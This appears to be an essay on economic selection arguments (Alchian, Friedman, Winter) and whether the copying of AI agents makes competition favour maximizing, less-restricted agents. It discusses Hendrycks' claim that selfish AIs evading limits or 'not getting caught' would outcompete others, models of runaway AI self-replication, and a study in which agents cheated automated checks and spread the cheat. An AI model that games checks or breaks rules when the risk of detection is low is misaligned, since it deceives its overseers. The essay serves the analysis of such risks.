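# Cheap copying, fast release cycles and selection among AI agents

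## The claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize

Economists usually model a firm as if it set its prices, output and methods to earn the largest possible profit, though hardly anyone supposes that managers calculate this way. A common defence of the model, borrowed from biology, is that firms that come close to maximizing profit grow while firms that fall far short lose money and close, so the firms left after enough competition behave much as the model predicts, whatever their managers intended. This selection argument, or market selection hypothesis, took its modern form in the early 1950s. A standing objection is that firms cannot reproduce themselves and change too slowly for natural selection to have much effect.

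That objection may not apply to AI agents. These are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that carry out tasks such as buying, negotiating or writing software with little supervision. A developer can run thousands of exact copies of one agent and release its successor within months. If agents compete for work, the selection argument might apply to them better than it ever did to firms, and competition might then favour agents that maximize an objective over agents built to stop short of the maximum. To judge this, we need to know what the argument claims and what conditions it requires.

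Here, an AI agent's "design" means its heritable part, which consists of its weights (the numbers set by training) and the instructions and software that determine its behavior and goals. An "instance" is one running copy of a design.

### Maximizers, satisficers and bounded aims

A maximizer is an agent or firm that always seeks more of its objective. For example, a bakery is a maximizer if it keeps changing its prices, recipes and opening hours as long as it expects some change to increase its profit.

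A satisficer stops searching once it finds a result it considers good enough. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who looked in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) for simplifications that would bring the theory of rational choice closer to what a real decision-maker can manage. Someone selling a house satisfices by deciding that $400,000 is enough and accepting the first offer that reaches it. A maximizer also stops searching when another week of waiting would cost more than it is likely to bring in, but the house seller stops without making that comparison.

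In a bounded-aim design, the builder limits either the AI's goal or how hard the AI pursues it. For example, an agent that books freight for a manufacturer might be told to get one shipment to Rotterdam by Friday for under $2,000, contact at most ten carriers, and then stop. If it accepts the first quote under the limit, it is also a satisficer. If it collects all ten quotes and takes the cheapest, it is maximizing, but only within this small task, and it does not look for more shipments or a bigger budget. The selection argument applies to both versions, since a rival agent without the limits might win more of the manufacturer's business.

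### Success relative to actual competitors

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that profit maximization is not a clear guide to action when the future is uncertain. Each action then has a spread of possible results, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Suppose one plan either earns 100 or loses 40, with equal chances, while another earns 20 for certain. The first has the higher average, 30 against 20, but turns out worse half the time. A firm can see afterwards which plan earned more, but it cannot choose between them beforehand just by aiming to maximize profit. Alchian objected that ranking plans by their averages disregards the spread and so begs the question of uncertainty.

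He proposed judging firms by their results instead of their motives. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. A profitable firm survives whether its profit came from careful analysis, habit or luck, and a firm that makes losses disappears. The standard is also relative, so a firm can succeed by doing better than its competitors even if none of them performs well.

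His best-known illustration has thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller knew. If the petrol moves to a different road, the traffic moves too, though no traveller has changed course. The same reasoning applies if wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others. More of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls without any firm having responded to the wage. This is sorting, a change in the shares of types that already exist, which does not require any new type to arise.

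Luck plays a large part in the theory, which Alchian illustrated with a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if their heirs take over, about a dozen after a thousand years. The number of surviving pairs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so a game a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management until one knows how many firms started out with it.

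Alchian then added purposeful behaviour back into his model. Managers copy what seems to have worked for others, such as a conventional markup or the usual accounting ratios, and sometimes they copy badly and hit on something better. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. He did not expect the process to reach the best possible behaviour. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down. How common a type of behaviour becomes depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Alchian saw no general reason to think that the behaviour most likely to survive is also likely to be tried.

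### The claim that survivors behave as if they maximized

Three years later, in a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman put selection to a more ambitious use. Critics had pointed out that businessmen do not consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue when they set prices. Friedman answered that one should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming he solves the equations of motion, even though he can't. Similarly, leaves lie around a tree as if each sought the most sunlight. Friedman noted that the leaf example resembled one of Alchian's, though he had come to it independently.

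Friedman argued that firms resemble the billiard player partly because of selection. He wrote that anything could determine what a firm does, including habit and random chance. If the firm's behaviour happens to match the rational and informed maximization of returns, it prospers and acquires the resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can survive only with money from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized returns, because that assumption sums up the conditions for survival.

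*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a journal issue on evolutionary theories of the firm, describes Friedman's claim as the extreme form of the selection argument and Alchian's as much milder. They differ mainly in the standard that survivors have to meet. If three bakeries earn 2, 4 and 6 in a town where the best possible methods would earn 10, then on Alchian's account all three survive for now, and the one earning 6 will probably outlast the others if competition tightens. On Friedman's account, an economist can predict the town's bread prices as if all three earned 10. Selection among the three cannot produce that result, because none of them has tried the methods that would earn 10.

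The two accounts also apply to different things. Friedman's hypothesis was that individual firms behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they had full knowledge of their costs and demand. Alchian predicted how the makeup of a whole population of firms would shift, and said explicitly that the prediction need not hold for any one firm. He had also warned that an economist who argues that behaviour will converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen "may be pushing his luck too far".

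Friedman wrote only that selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize. He gave more weight to the fact that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless problems and its predictions had repeatedly held up. He would therefore still have evidence about firms if the selection argument were flawed. AI agents have no comparable record, so anyone who expects competition to leave only maximizers among them is relying almost entirely on the selection argument.

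### What must hold for selection to favour maximizers

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, treated Friedman's passage as a claim about a process and asked when that process would produce maximizers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, remarks that this critique is much less well known than the essay it answers. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, formally compared the orthodox analysis of a competitive industry with a selection model, stating the model's assumptions and proving a theorem about the outcome. On this approach, the claim that competition produces maximizers has to be derived from assumptions about how firms behave and grow, because it does not follow from competition alone.

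Working through Friedman's passage with Winter's question in hand turns up five conditions.

1. Behaviour must persist. If a firm picks its prices by chance each year, a good year enriches the firm without making next year's prices any better. Friedman allowed random chance as a cause of behaviour, but selection can do nothing with behaviour that does not last.
2. Profitable firms must expand. They can do so by reinvesting their earnings or by attracting outside investors. A firm that does neither may be very profitable and still never account for more of the market.
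3. They must keep the same behaviour as they expand. A bakery that opens nine branches under nine new managers may end up with one shop run the old way and nine run differently.
4. Maximizing firms must be present to be selected. Selection picks among the behaviours that somebody has tried.
5. The environment must hold still long enough for differences in profit to add up to large differences in size.

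The fourth and much of the fifth are already in Alchian. On the fourth, he wrote that success comes from the actions actually tried and "not from some set of perfect actions". On the fifth, he argued that a firm in a changing environment cannot compare the results of different actions, and that trial and error becomes a matter of survival or death.

The fifth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because selection changes the environment it works in. Suppose one bakery's methods are the most profitable at the current price of bread. The bakery expands, more bread reaches the market, and the price falls. At the lower price, another bakery's methods may be the most profitable. Starting with the right methods is therefore not enough for the original bakery to keep winning. Its methods must also suit each new price that its growth brings about, or it must keep revising them correctly.

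*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes later models by Carroll and Harrison, calibrated to a large empirical literature, in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to approach a steady state. In many cases, a stronger strategy never displaced a weaker one that had gained an early foothold. The same work also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of its skill and its luck. When luck carries over from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common, the best results increasingly come from luck over time, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. These results make it unsafe to infer from a firm's survival that its behaviour was the best available, though they do not show that selection among firms always fails.

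### A satisficer that outgrows a maximizer

The second condition can fail even when everything else is in place. Suppose two firms each start with capital of 100. The maximizer earns 20 percent a year on its capital. The satisficer earns 8 percent, counts anything over 5 percent as good enough, and has stopped looking for improvements. The maximizer pays all its profit to its owners, while the satisficer reinvests all of its profit.

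After ten years the maximizer still has capital of 100 and the satisficer has about 216. After thirty years the maximizer still has 100 and the satisficer has about 1,006, so the less profitable firm holds roughly nine tenths of the capital. The maximizer has made no mistake, since its owners wanted income and it paid them as much as it could.

What decides the contest is the return multiplied by the share of profit that the firm puts back:

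growth rate = return on capital × share of profit reinvested

With a 20 percent return, the maximizer outgrows the satisficer, which grows at 8 percent a year, only if it reinvests more than 40 percent of its profit. If it reinvests half, it grows at 10 percent a year and needs about 120 years to go from half of the two firms' combined capital to nine tenths. If it reinvests everything, it needs about 21 years. The fifth condition therefore depends on the second, because the less the profitable firm reinvests, the longer the market has to stay the same.

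A defender of Friedman could reply that the owners might invest their dividends in a second business, or that outside investors might notice the 20 percent return and want a share. This saves the argument only if the second business works the way the first one did, which is the third condition again. The example also holds the two returns fixed, but they would change in a real market. As the satisficer added capacity, prices would fall and squeeze its thinner margin first, so its growth would slow well before it owned the whole industry. But it would have no reason to close while it still made a profit, and its rival would not be adding the output that could push it into loss.

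Later economists proved that surviving firms need not be maximizers, even in some markets where firms do use their profits to grow. The example works without that mathematics because it assumes only that a firm can earn a profit without using it to grow.

### Routines as the inherited element

If selection can work only on behaviour that persists, a theory of selection among firms should say what persists. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) proposed that it is routines, a firm's settled ways of doing things, such as how it sets a price, when it replaces a machine and how much it spends on research. Routines play the part of genes, because a firm carries most of them over from year to year and the market rewards some sets more than others.

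Nelson and Winter assumed that firms want profit, but not that they maximize it. A firm has certain capabilities and decision rules, and it searches for better ones by trying something new or imitating a competitor. Because a firm can change a routine on purpose and keep the change, their theory is partly Lamarckian, after the naturalist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. This differs greatly from biology, where mutation is undirected. Firms also have no offspring, so a successful routine spreads mostly through the growth of the firm that has it or through imitation by others.

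Nelson and Winter simulated their theory. Productive and profitable firms gained advantages that helped them succeed further, while declining firms tended to keep declining, and industries that began with many equal-sized firms tended to become concentrated. This tendency was weaker when firms searched mainly by imitating instead of innovating, and stronger when technology advanced quickly. In these models, an industry's history depends on how firms search and how easily they can imitate each other, as well as on which routine is best.

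Do copying and fast release give AI agents the conditions for selection that firms lack? An agent's inherited element is its design, which is much easier to identify than a firm's routine. A developer can store the design, run it on as many machines as the developer can pay for, and replace it within months. Copying most directly affects whether successful behaviour stays the same as it spreads. Fast release could help selection by allowing more rounds before the market changes, or harm it if developers replace a design before its advantage can affect which designs spread. Neither copying nor fast release guarantees that an agent's earnings pay for more copies of it, or that a maximizing design is available to select.

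## What copying changes: firms cannot reproduce themselves, AI agents can

Some companies stay much more efficient than their competitors for years, yet they rarely take over the economy by founding more companies like themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen treats this as a puzzle in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. If the best firm in an industry could start ten more just like it, and each of those could start another ten, most businesses today should descend from a single excellent firm from fifty years ago. In practice, successful firms tend to become sluggish, and the companies that displace them may have no connection to them.

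### Why firms do not evolve

Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and Branwen argues that firms lack only replication. When a bacterium divides, it is hard to tell the copy from the original, but a large company's new division has different staff and may have nothing of what made the parent successful. Buying a competitor does not replicate the buyer either, because the competitor keeps its own character. A company may even fail to reproduce itself over time, which is one way to describe its ageing.

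The claim that firms cannot reproduce themselves is slightly overstated. A hamburger chain does in a sense, since it copies its menu, kitchen layout and manual in thousands of places. But that works for tasks simple enough to write down, and it is hard to think of a research laboratory or an investment bank that has copied itself this way.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, treats the obstacle as a matter of quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, starts from the Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation. In its simplest form it reads:

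change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness and the trait

The covariance is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half the firms in an industry have a useful habit and leave an average of 1.2 successors each, while the other half leave 0.8. If successors are exact copies, the share of firms with the habit rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. If a successor keeps only half of what set its parent apart from the average, the share rises to 55 percent. This loss compounds, so a firm's great-great-grandchild keeps only a sixteenth of what made the firm unusual, and selection from four generations ago has almost no remaining effect.

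DNA copying is far more accurate, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage can therefore spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can follow. Yudkowsky estimates that even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have had ten generations at most. He concludes that people design the complicated features of corporations, and that bankruptcy only sorts them a little afterwards. Branwen similarly argues that bankruptcy provides little information, since a firm may have made billions of decisions and there is no way to tell which of them made it fail.

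A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can have dramatic effects without building anything complicated. If a type that spreads without restraint already exists, even if it is rare, selection may only have to make it common. Developers can build a maximizing agent on purpose, so competition would not have to produce one through many rounds of variation and selection. Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore stricter than the claim about maximizers requires, except for inheritance, which is still necessary because selection cannot make a trait common if the copies lose it.

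### The case that AI removes the obstacle

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Branwen's puzzle and argues that it will not apply to companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign it to a thousand projects. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which would review every product directly. Investors could make a hundred copies of an AI founder, give each $100 million and send each into a different industry, which nobody can do with Elon Musk today. If another AI proved to be a better founder, investors would copy that one for the next set of companies.

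Patel says he is only 25 percent sure this roughly describes how such firms will work, and his essay assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the research group's own work. None of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee. So for now, copying multiplies agents that can do part of a firm's work.

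In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI agents to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects users to give their agents different goals and limits, developers to build new agents from old ones, and companies to adopt the agents that perform best.

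Hendrycks expects agents with weaker limits to outcompete more restricted ones. An agent told never to break the law must pass up some profitable opportunities that an agent told not to get caught can take when the risk is low. He also writes that AIs could go through many generations in a few minutes, because programs could copy and edit their own code as fast as the hardware allows. This is a forecast about future AIs that redesign themselves, not a description of how developers release models today.

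Hendrycks concludes that selection favours selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whatever they intend. Selfish AIs need not be maximizers. An agent that keeps making its owner's filing system tidier is a maximizer, but few owners would pay for more copies of it. His argument therefore supports the claim about maximizers only where seeking more of an objective helps an agent to spread.

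### Five premises

Neither author sets out the full argument that competition among AI agents will favour maximizers. It needs five premises:

1. Copies inherit the original's aims.
2. Success turns into more copies.
3. The variants include maximizers.
4. Maximizers grow faster than other designs.
5. There is enough time for the difference in growth to decide which designs become common.

Most of these premises are also conditions for selection among firms. The claim that maximizers grow faster is listed separately because it is not always true, as the example of the two firms showed. The argument depends on all five premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 33 percent sure that all five hold.

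Copying bears most directly on whether aims survive and whether success leads to more copies.

### What a copy inherits

Suppose a manufacturer wants to duplicate an agent that books its freight well. The largest part to copy is the model's weights, which take up two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. A computer can copy the weights exactly and verify the copy.

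Much of what makes a worker valuable is hard to write down. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, gives the example of a senior lawyer who has developed an instinct for complex cases but cannot explain it. A firm that wants another such lawyer must hire one or spend years training one. AI models also have abilities that nobody can spell out, but these abilities are in the weights, so copying the weights copies them too. The weights are much closer to the "corporate DNA" that Branwen found missing in firms.

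The instructions and tools are text and software, so the manufacturer can copy them exactly too. They determine much of the agent's aim. Depending on the instructions, the same weights can produce an agent that gets a shipment to Rotterdam for under $2,000 and stops, or one that keeps looking for ways to cut the freight bill. If a rival rents the same model from the same developer, it gets the use of the weights but writes its own instructions, so its agent may not have the same aim. Training leaves some tendencies in the weights, such as how readily a model gives up on a hard task, so the rival's agent may still share part of the original's character. But the rival can count on copying the original's aims only if it copies the whole design.

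Agents may also store notes about their past work, such as which carriers deliver late. The manufacturer can copy these notes too, and they then work like additional instructions. Sometimes the owner has to leave them out, for instance because they contain a client's confidential information. After the copy is made, each agent books different shipments and stores different notes, so the two may behave less and less alike.

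Whole teams can be copied for the same reason. Software can specify which agent does each job and which agent checks the result, so a second team can have the same structure as well as the same members. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. They use the example to show a drawback of copying, which is that agents with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail together.

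Some of what makes an agent successful is not in any of these files. At another company, a copy of the freight agent would have no customers, no accounts with carriers, no credit, no record of past shipments and no authority to sign a contract. Patel expects such things to keep firms distinct even when skilled labour is trivial to copy. General Motors could run engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it without stealing them. Chatterji and colleagues are less sure that such secrets would last, because a capable AI might work out a competitor's intellectual property.

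If the manufacturer makes the copy, the second agent has most of these things immediately, because it works under the same contracts and uses the same accounts. Copying is therefore more complete within a company than between companies. A bakery that opened nine branches, each run by a copy of the same AI manager, could keep its behaviour consistent as it grew, which is difficult for human-run firms.

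Inheritance from one version to the next is less exact. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and train new ones from them. One IBM model had 146 descendants in a five-generation family tree. The researchers compared the models' licences, languages, tasks and documentation, and found models in the same family were more alike than random pairs.

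They also found that two models trained from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each child would differ from the parent in its own way, and the siblings would be further apart. Developers must therefore have been making similar changes on purpose. For example, models moved over time from supporting many languages to supporting only English. These findings show that developers can change a lineage's traits quickly while the lineage continues. They don't show whether an aim survives when a developer trains a successor, because none of them measure aims.

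Hendrycks says that inheritance needs only some similarity between one version and the next, and that reusing the same training data would be enough. Some similarity is enough for selection to have an effect, but the size of the effect depends on how much similarity there is, as in the example where successors kept half of their parents' difference. The premise about aims is therefore secure for exact copies of a whole design, but for successors it depends on what the developer keeps.

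### The cost of running a copy

Hendrycks writes that an AI could "multiply itself perfectly without limit". This is nearly true of the AI's file, but each copy needs chips to run on before it can do any work. Chatterji and colleagues describe AI labour as having a high fixed cost and a marginal cost close to zero. Patel writes that "the marginal copy costs pennies", but he also names computing power as the limit.

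The rental price of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that is still widely used, gives an idea of the cost. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour from an index of transactions in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. Renting one chip for a year would cost about $24,000 at the lower price and $31,000 at the higher one.

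Newer chips cost more to rent, though estimates of how much vary. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, including cheaper models such as the RTX 5090. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists two of Nvidia's data-centre chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour at the end of that month. At these rates, renting one chip continuously for a year costs about $48,000 to $95,000.

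A large model runs on several chips together, and those chips can serve many instances at once. Suppose eight H100s can run 40 instances of the freight agent. At $2.74 an hour per chip, the eight cost about $22 an hour, or 55 cents per instance. Running around the clock, each instance would cost about $4,800 a year, and 10,000 instances would cost $48 million. The number 40 is invented, and the real number varies widely with the model and the task. But under any realistic assumption, running 10,000 instances costs far more than copying the file.

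Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI charged $14 in early 2026 for a million tokens written by its GPT-5.2 model and $0.40 for a million from the much smaller GPT-5 nano. An agent that writes a million tokens a day would cost about $5,100 a year on GPT-5.2 and $146 on GPT-5 nano, not counting the charge for the text it reads. The same budget would pay for 35 times as many instances of the smaller model.

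The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of matching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The 2025 paper *The Price of Progress* cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Even the slowest of these rates would let an owner with a fixed budget run three times as many agents of the same ability after a year.

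Chips have recently become more expensive to rent, even as AI ability has become cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip. Ability gets cheaper mainly because better models and software get more out of each chip, while buyers still compete for the chips.

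That competition limits the total number of instances across all designs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. It also estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power, because newer hardware suits the work better. Demand appears to be growing even faster, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was far outpacing the growth in supply.

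A single group of users can exceed these rates for a while. Epoch AI found that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's own researchers, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000. Total capacity is growing only a few-fold a year, so growth like that soon has to stop or take chips from other uses. Scarce chips make designs compete, because one design's additional instances run on chips that another design could have used.

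New computing capacity is slow and expensive to build. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. The site has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

### Who turns success into copies

When customers rent an agent, its success can lead to more copies almost immediately. A new customer starts a task, the developer's system starts an instance, and the customer's payment covers the cost. Nobody has to save up profit first, as a bakery does before it opens a branch. If the developer has spare chips, the number of instances could double in a day. Renting is the fastest way to multiply the weights, but it is also the least likely to produce copies with the same aims, because customers bring their own instructions.

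Once the spare chips run out, somebody has to pay for more, and the arithmetic resembles that of the two firms. Suppose each instance of the freight agent costs $4,800 a year to run and brings in $6,000. If its owner spends the whole $1,200 surplus on more instances, their number grows by 25 percent a year. If the owner instead spends three quarters of the surplus on training a successor, growth falls to about 6 percent. If chip rents rise by 40 percent, roughly the increase in H100 contract prices over that winter, each instance costs $6,720 a year and loses money.

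Successful companies do seem to gain computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In a separate analysis, it linked Anthropic's rapid growth in computing power to its catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding. But funding depends on what investors expect, so a design can gain instances before it has earned anything. Anthropic also uses its chips for research and training, and it has replaced its models several times since 2023. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that any one design's earnings paid for more copies of it.

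A small number of companies make the decision. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to others, but their managers can still favour one design over a more profitable one, or keep chips for their own research. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, go further and compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Successful AI agents can therefore multiply much faster than successful firms ever could, but only as far as people choose to pay for the copies and have the chips to run them.

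### Cowen's objection and the models since

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hendrycks had neglected these human choices. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions from verbal arguments and offered no formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. In that model, people could also give AIs contracts that reward good results, as they do with employees, and stop investing in AIs that do no useful work.

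Such models have since appeared. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), firms own machines whose software divides their output between consumer goods and new machines that carry the same software. In the efficient outcome, each machine makes exactly one replacement, and the rest of its output goes to consumers. If a small error in the code made one machine produce 1.01 replacements and no one intervened, its descendants would grow in number by 1 percent each round, while the number of other machines stayed constant.

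If buyers can read the software perfectly, faulty machines sell for less, profit-maximizing firms use fewer of them, and the faulty machines die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine produces, they can hardly tell a slightly faulty machine from a good one. As the fault gets smaller, its effect on the price shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage it gives. In a simple case, halving the fault would halve the advantage but cut the price penalty to a quarter. Small faults therefore always spread, however precise the signal, and the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

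This partly answers Cowen, because buyers in the model pay more for machines that appear to serve them, and that is still not enough. But Ely and Szentes assume what the argument about AI agents has to establish. Their machines pass on their software and turn part of their output directly into copies, without a developer deciding whether to make another. The software that wins is also the kind that makes the most machines, which is not necessarily the kind that earns its owner the most profit.

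Later models give people more control over which AIs reproduce. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) treats fitness as the amount of computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. Lo and Zhao come closest to Cowen's first suggestion. In their model, AI instances either use some of their resources to help people or use everything to make more of themselves. Helping slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times. But instances of a lineage can fail together, and people may then restore the instances that helped them.

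A lineage that mixes helping people with replicating can then grow faster over the long run than one that only replicates. This requires that people can tell which instances helped them. If they make too many mistakes, selection favours no helping at all. The same happens once AIs can do enough of the restoring themselves, even if people judge perfectly.

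## Exact copies and the supply of variation

Selection needs copies that resemble the original and designs that differ from one another. Copying a file exactly provides the resemblance but no variation. If a company staffs its whole freight department with copies of one agent, competition inside the department can't make one design more common than another, however many copies there are.

A generation here means one round in which owners add or drop instances. It could last a day, so it is usually much shorter than a release cycle, the time between one model version and its successor.

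### How much selection can do with the variation it has

Suppose several designs share the available chips. Design i has a share xᵢ of the instances, and each of its instances becomes fᵢ instances in the next generation, so fᵢ is its growth factor. The average growth factor is

f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ

and design i's share in the next generation is xᵢfᵢ / f̄. Designs that grow faster than the average gain share, and the others lose it.

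Now let zᵢ be any trait with a number attached, such as how many carriers a freight agent contacts before it stops. If every copy is exact, the average of the trait changes only because the shares change:

change in average z = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ/f̄ − 1)zᵢ = Cov(f/f̄, z)

The last step works because f/f̄ averages to 1. This is the simple form of the Price equation, which Yudkowsky applied to corporations. If successors differ from their originals, the equation needs a second term:

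change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (successors' z − original's z)

The average in the second term is weighted by the new shares. The first term measures selection, and the second measures how the trait changes as it passes from one generation to the next, whether through copying errors or deliberate changes.

The biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem of 1930 follows from taking the growth factor itself as the trait. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so with exact copying

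change in f̄ = Var(f) / f̄

Harris derives both results before turning to AI. Because a variance is never negative, the average growth factor never falls, and it rises faster the more the designs differ.

If two equally common designs have growth factors of 1.10 and 1.00, the average is 1.05. Each design is 0.05 away from the average, so the variance is 0.0025, and after one generation the average rises by 0.0025/1.05 to about 1.052. The faster design's share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent in that generation, to 72 percent after ten generations, and to 99 percent after fifty. By then there is hardly any variance left, and the average rises by less than 0.0001 per generation. Once the slower design is gone, the average stays at 1.10. A design with a growth factor of 1.20 may be possible, but selection will not produce it from exact copies of the 1.10 design.

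Exact copying removes one handicap that organisms have. In a biological model that Harris works through, the fittest type can lose because too many of its offspring are defective. If fitness is the height of the ground and nearby points stand for slightly different traits, most mutated offspring of a type on a tall, narrow hill land on low ground. With two traits and copying errors about as large as the hill is wide, the population on that hill grows at only 38 percent of the rate at its peak. A population on a hill half as tall and ten times as wide grows at about 90 percent of its own peak rate, which is 45 percent of the taller hill's peak rate, so it wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. With exact copies, each design grows at its full rate, so a finely tuned AI design can spread where a finely tuned organism might not.

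Both equations compare a design with the average, so a design with limits gains no share from a benefit that all designs receive equally. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but does not become more common, because every member of the species benefits equally. A cautious freight agent could be in the same position. If its caution persuades a government not to ban freight agents, its reckless rivals stay in business too, and it gains no share.

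### A million instances of one design

Suppose a company runs a million instances of one design. By luck, some get better clients and earn more, so the company starts extra copies of those and shuts down the ones that earned least. The copies it favoured are identical to the ones it shut down, so the million instances count as one variant for selection, and the next generation is the same as the last. In the Price equation, the trait value z is the same for every instance, so its covariance with fitness is zero however unequally the instances multiply.

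Exact copies do, however, provide many observations of the same variant, which helps whoever is selecting among agents. A firm has only one history, and it is hard to tell how much of it was luck. The owner of two agent designs can run each on a million tasks. If one design succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 50.5 percent, the gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a thousand tasks each, the same gap would be less than a quarter of its standard error, too small to show which design was better.

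Instances of one design don't always behave alike, because each responds to what it has read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments on agents that work in groups and can cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Cheating arose spontaneously and spread through the shared context. The same cheat spread less when the record labelled it as rejected, and warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. Many agents cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt.

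Instances with the same weights and instructions can still differ in the habits they pick up and record in their notes. If the owner copies a successful team's notes into new teams, the habits are copied too, and selection can act on them. If every instance starts with an empty record, a habit is lost when the instance that picked it up ends.

### Replicators that hardly evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky also considers molecular machines that copy themselves with digital accuracy through thousands of generations. He argues that although they replicate far better than any corporation, they would hardly evolve if their builders encrypted each device's building instructions so that one changed bit would scramble the whole text. The Foresight Institute, which studies nanotechnology, had suggested this precaution. A copying error would then make the instructions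 useless, so the device could not pass on a slightly altered version. With almost no variation in traits, the covariance in the Price equation is almost zero.

Yudkowsky then considers whether variation could be inherited despite the encryption. An assembly error might be copied without any change to the instructions, as when a faulty robot arm builds another arm with the same fault. If the fault cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the faulty type would still need about 100 million generations, or more than 3,000 years, to double its numbers relative to the normal type. The machines would run out of material long before that, because the descendants of a single device, doubling every 1,000 seconds, would outnumber the atoms in the solar system in a little over two days. After that, new generations could be built only if old devices kept dying and freeing up their atoms.

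Besides replication and scarcity, Yudkowsky requires substantial variation in traits and in reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate inheritance over long periods, and frequent replacement of a good part of the population. These conditions must hold through many rounds.

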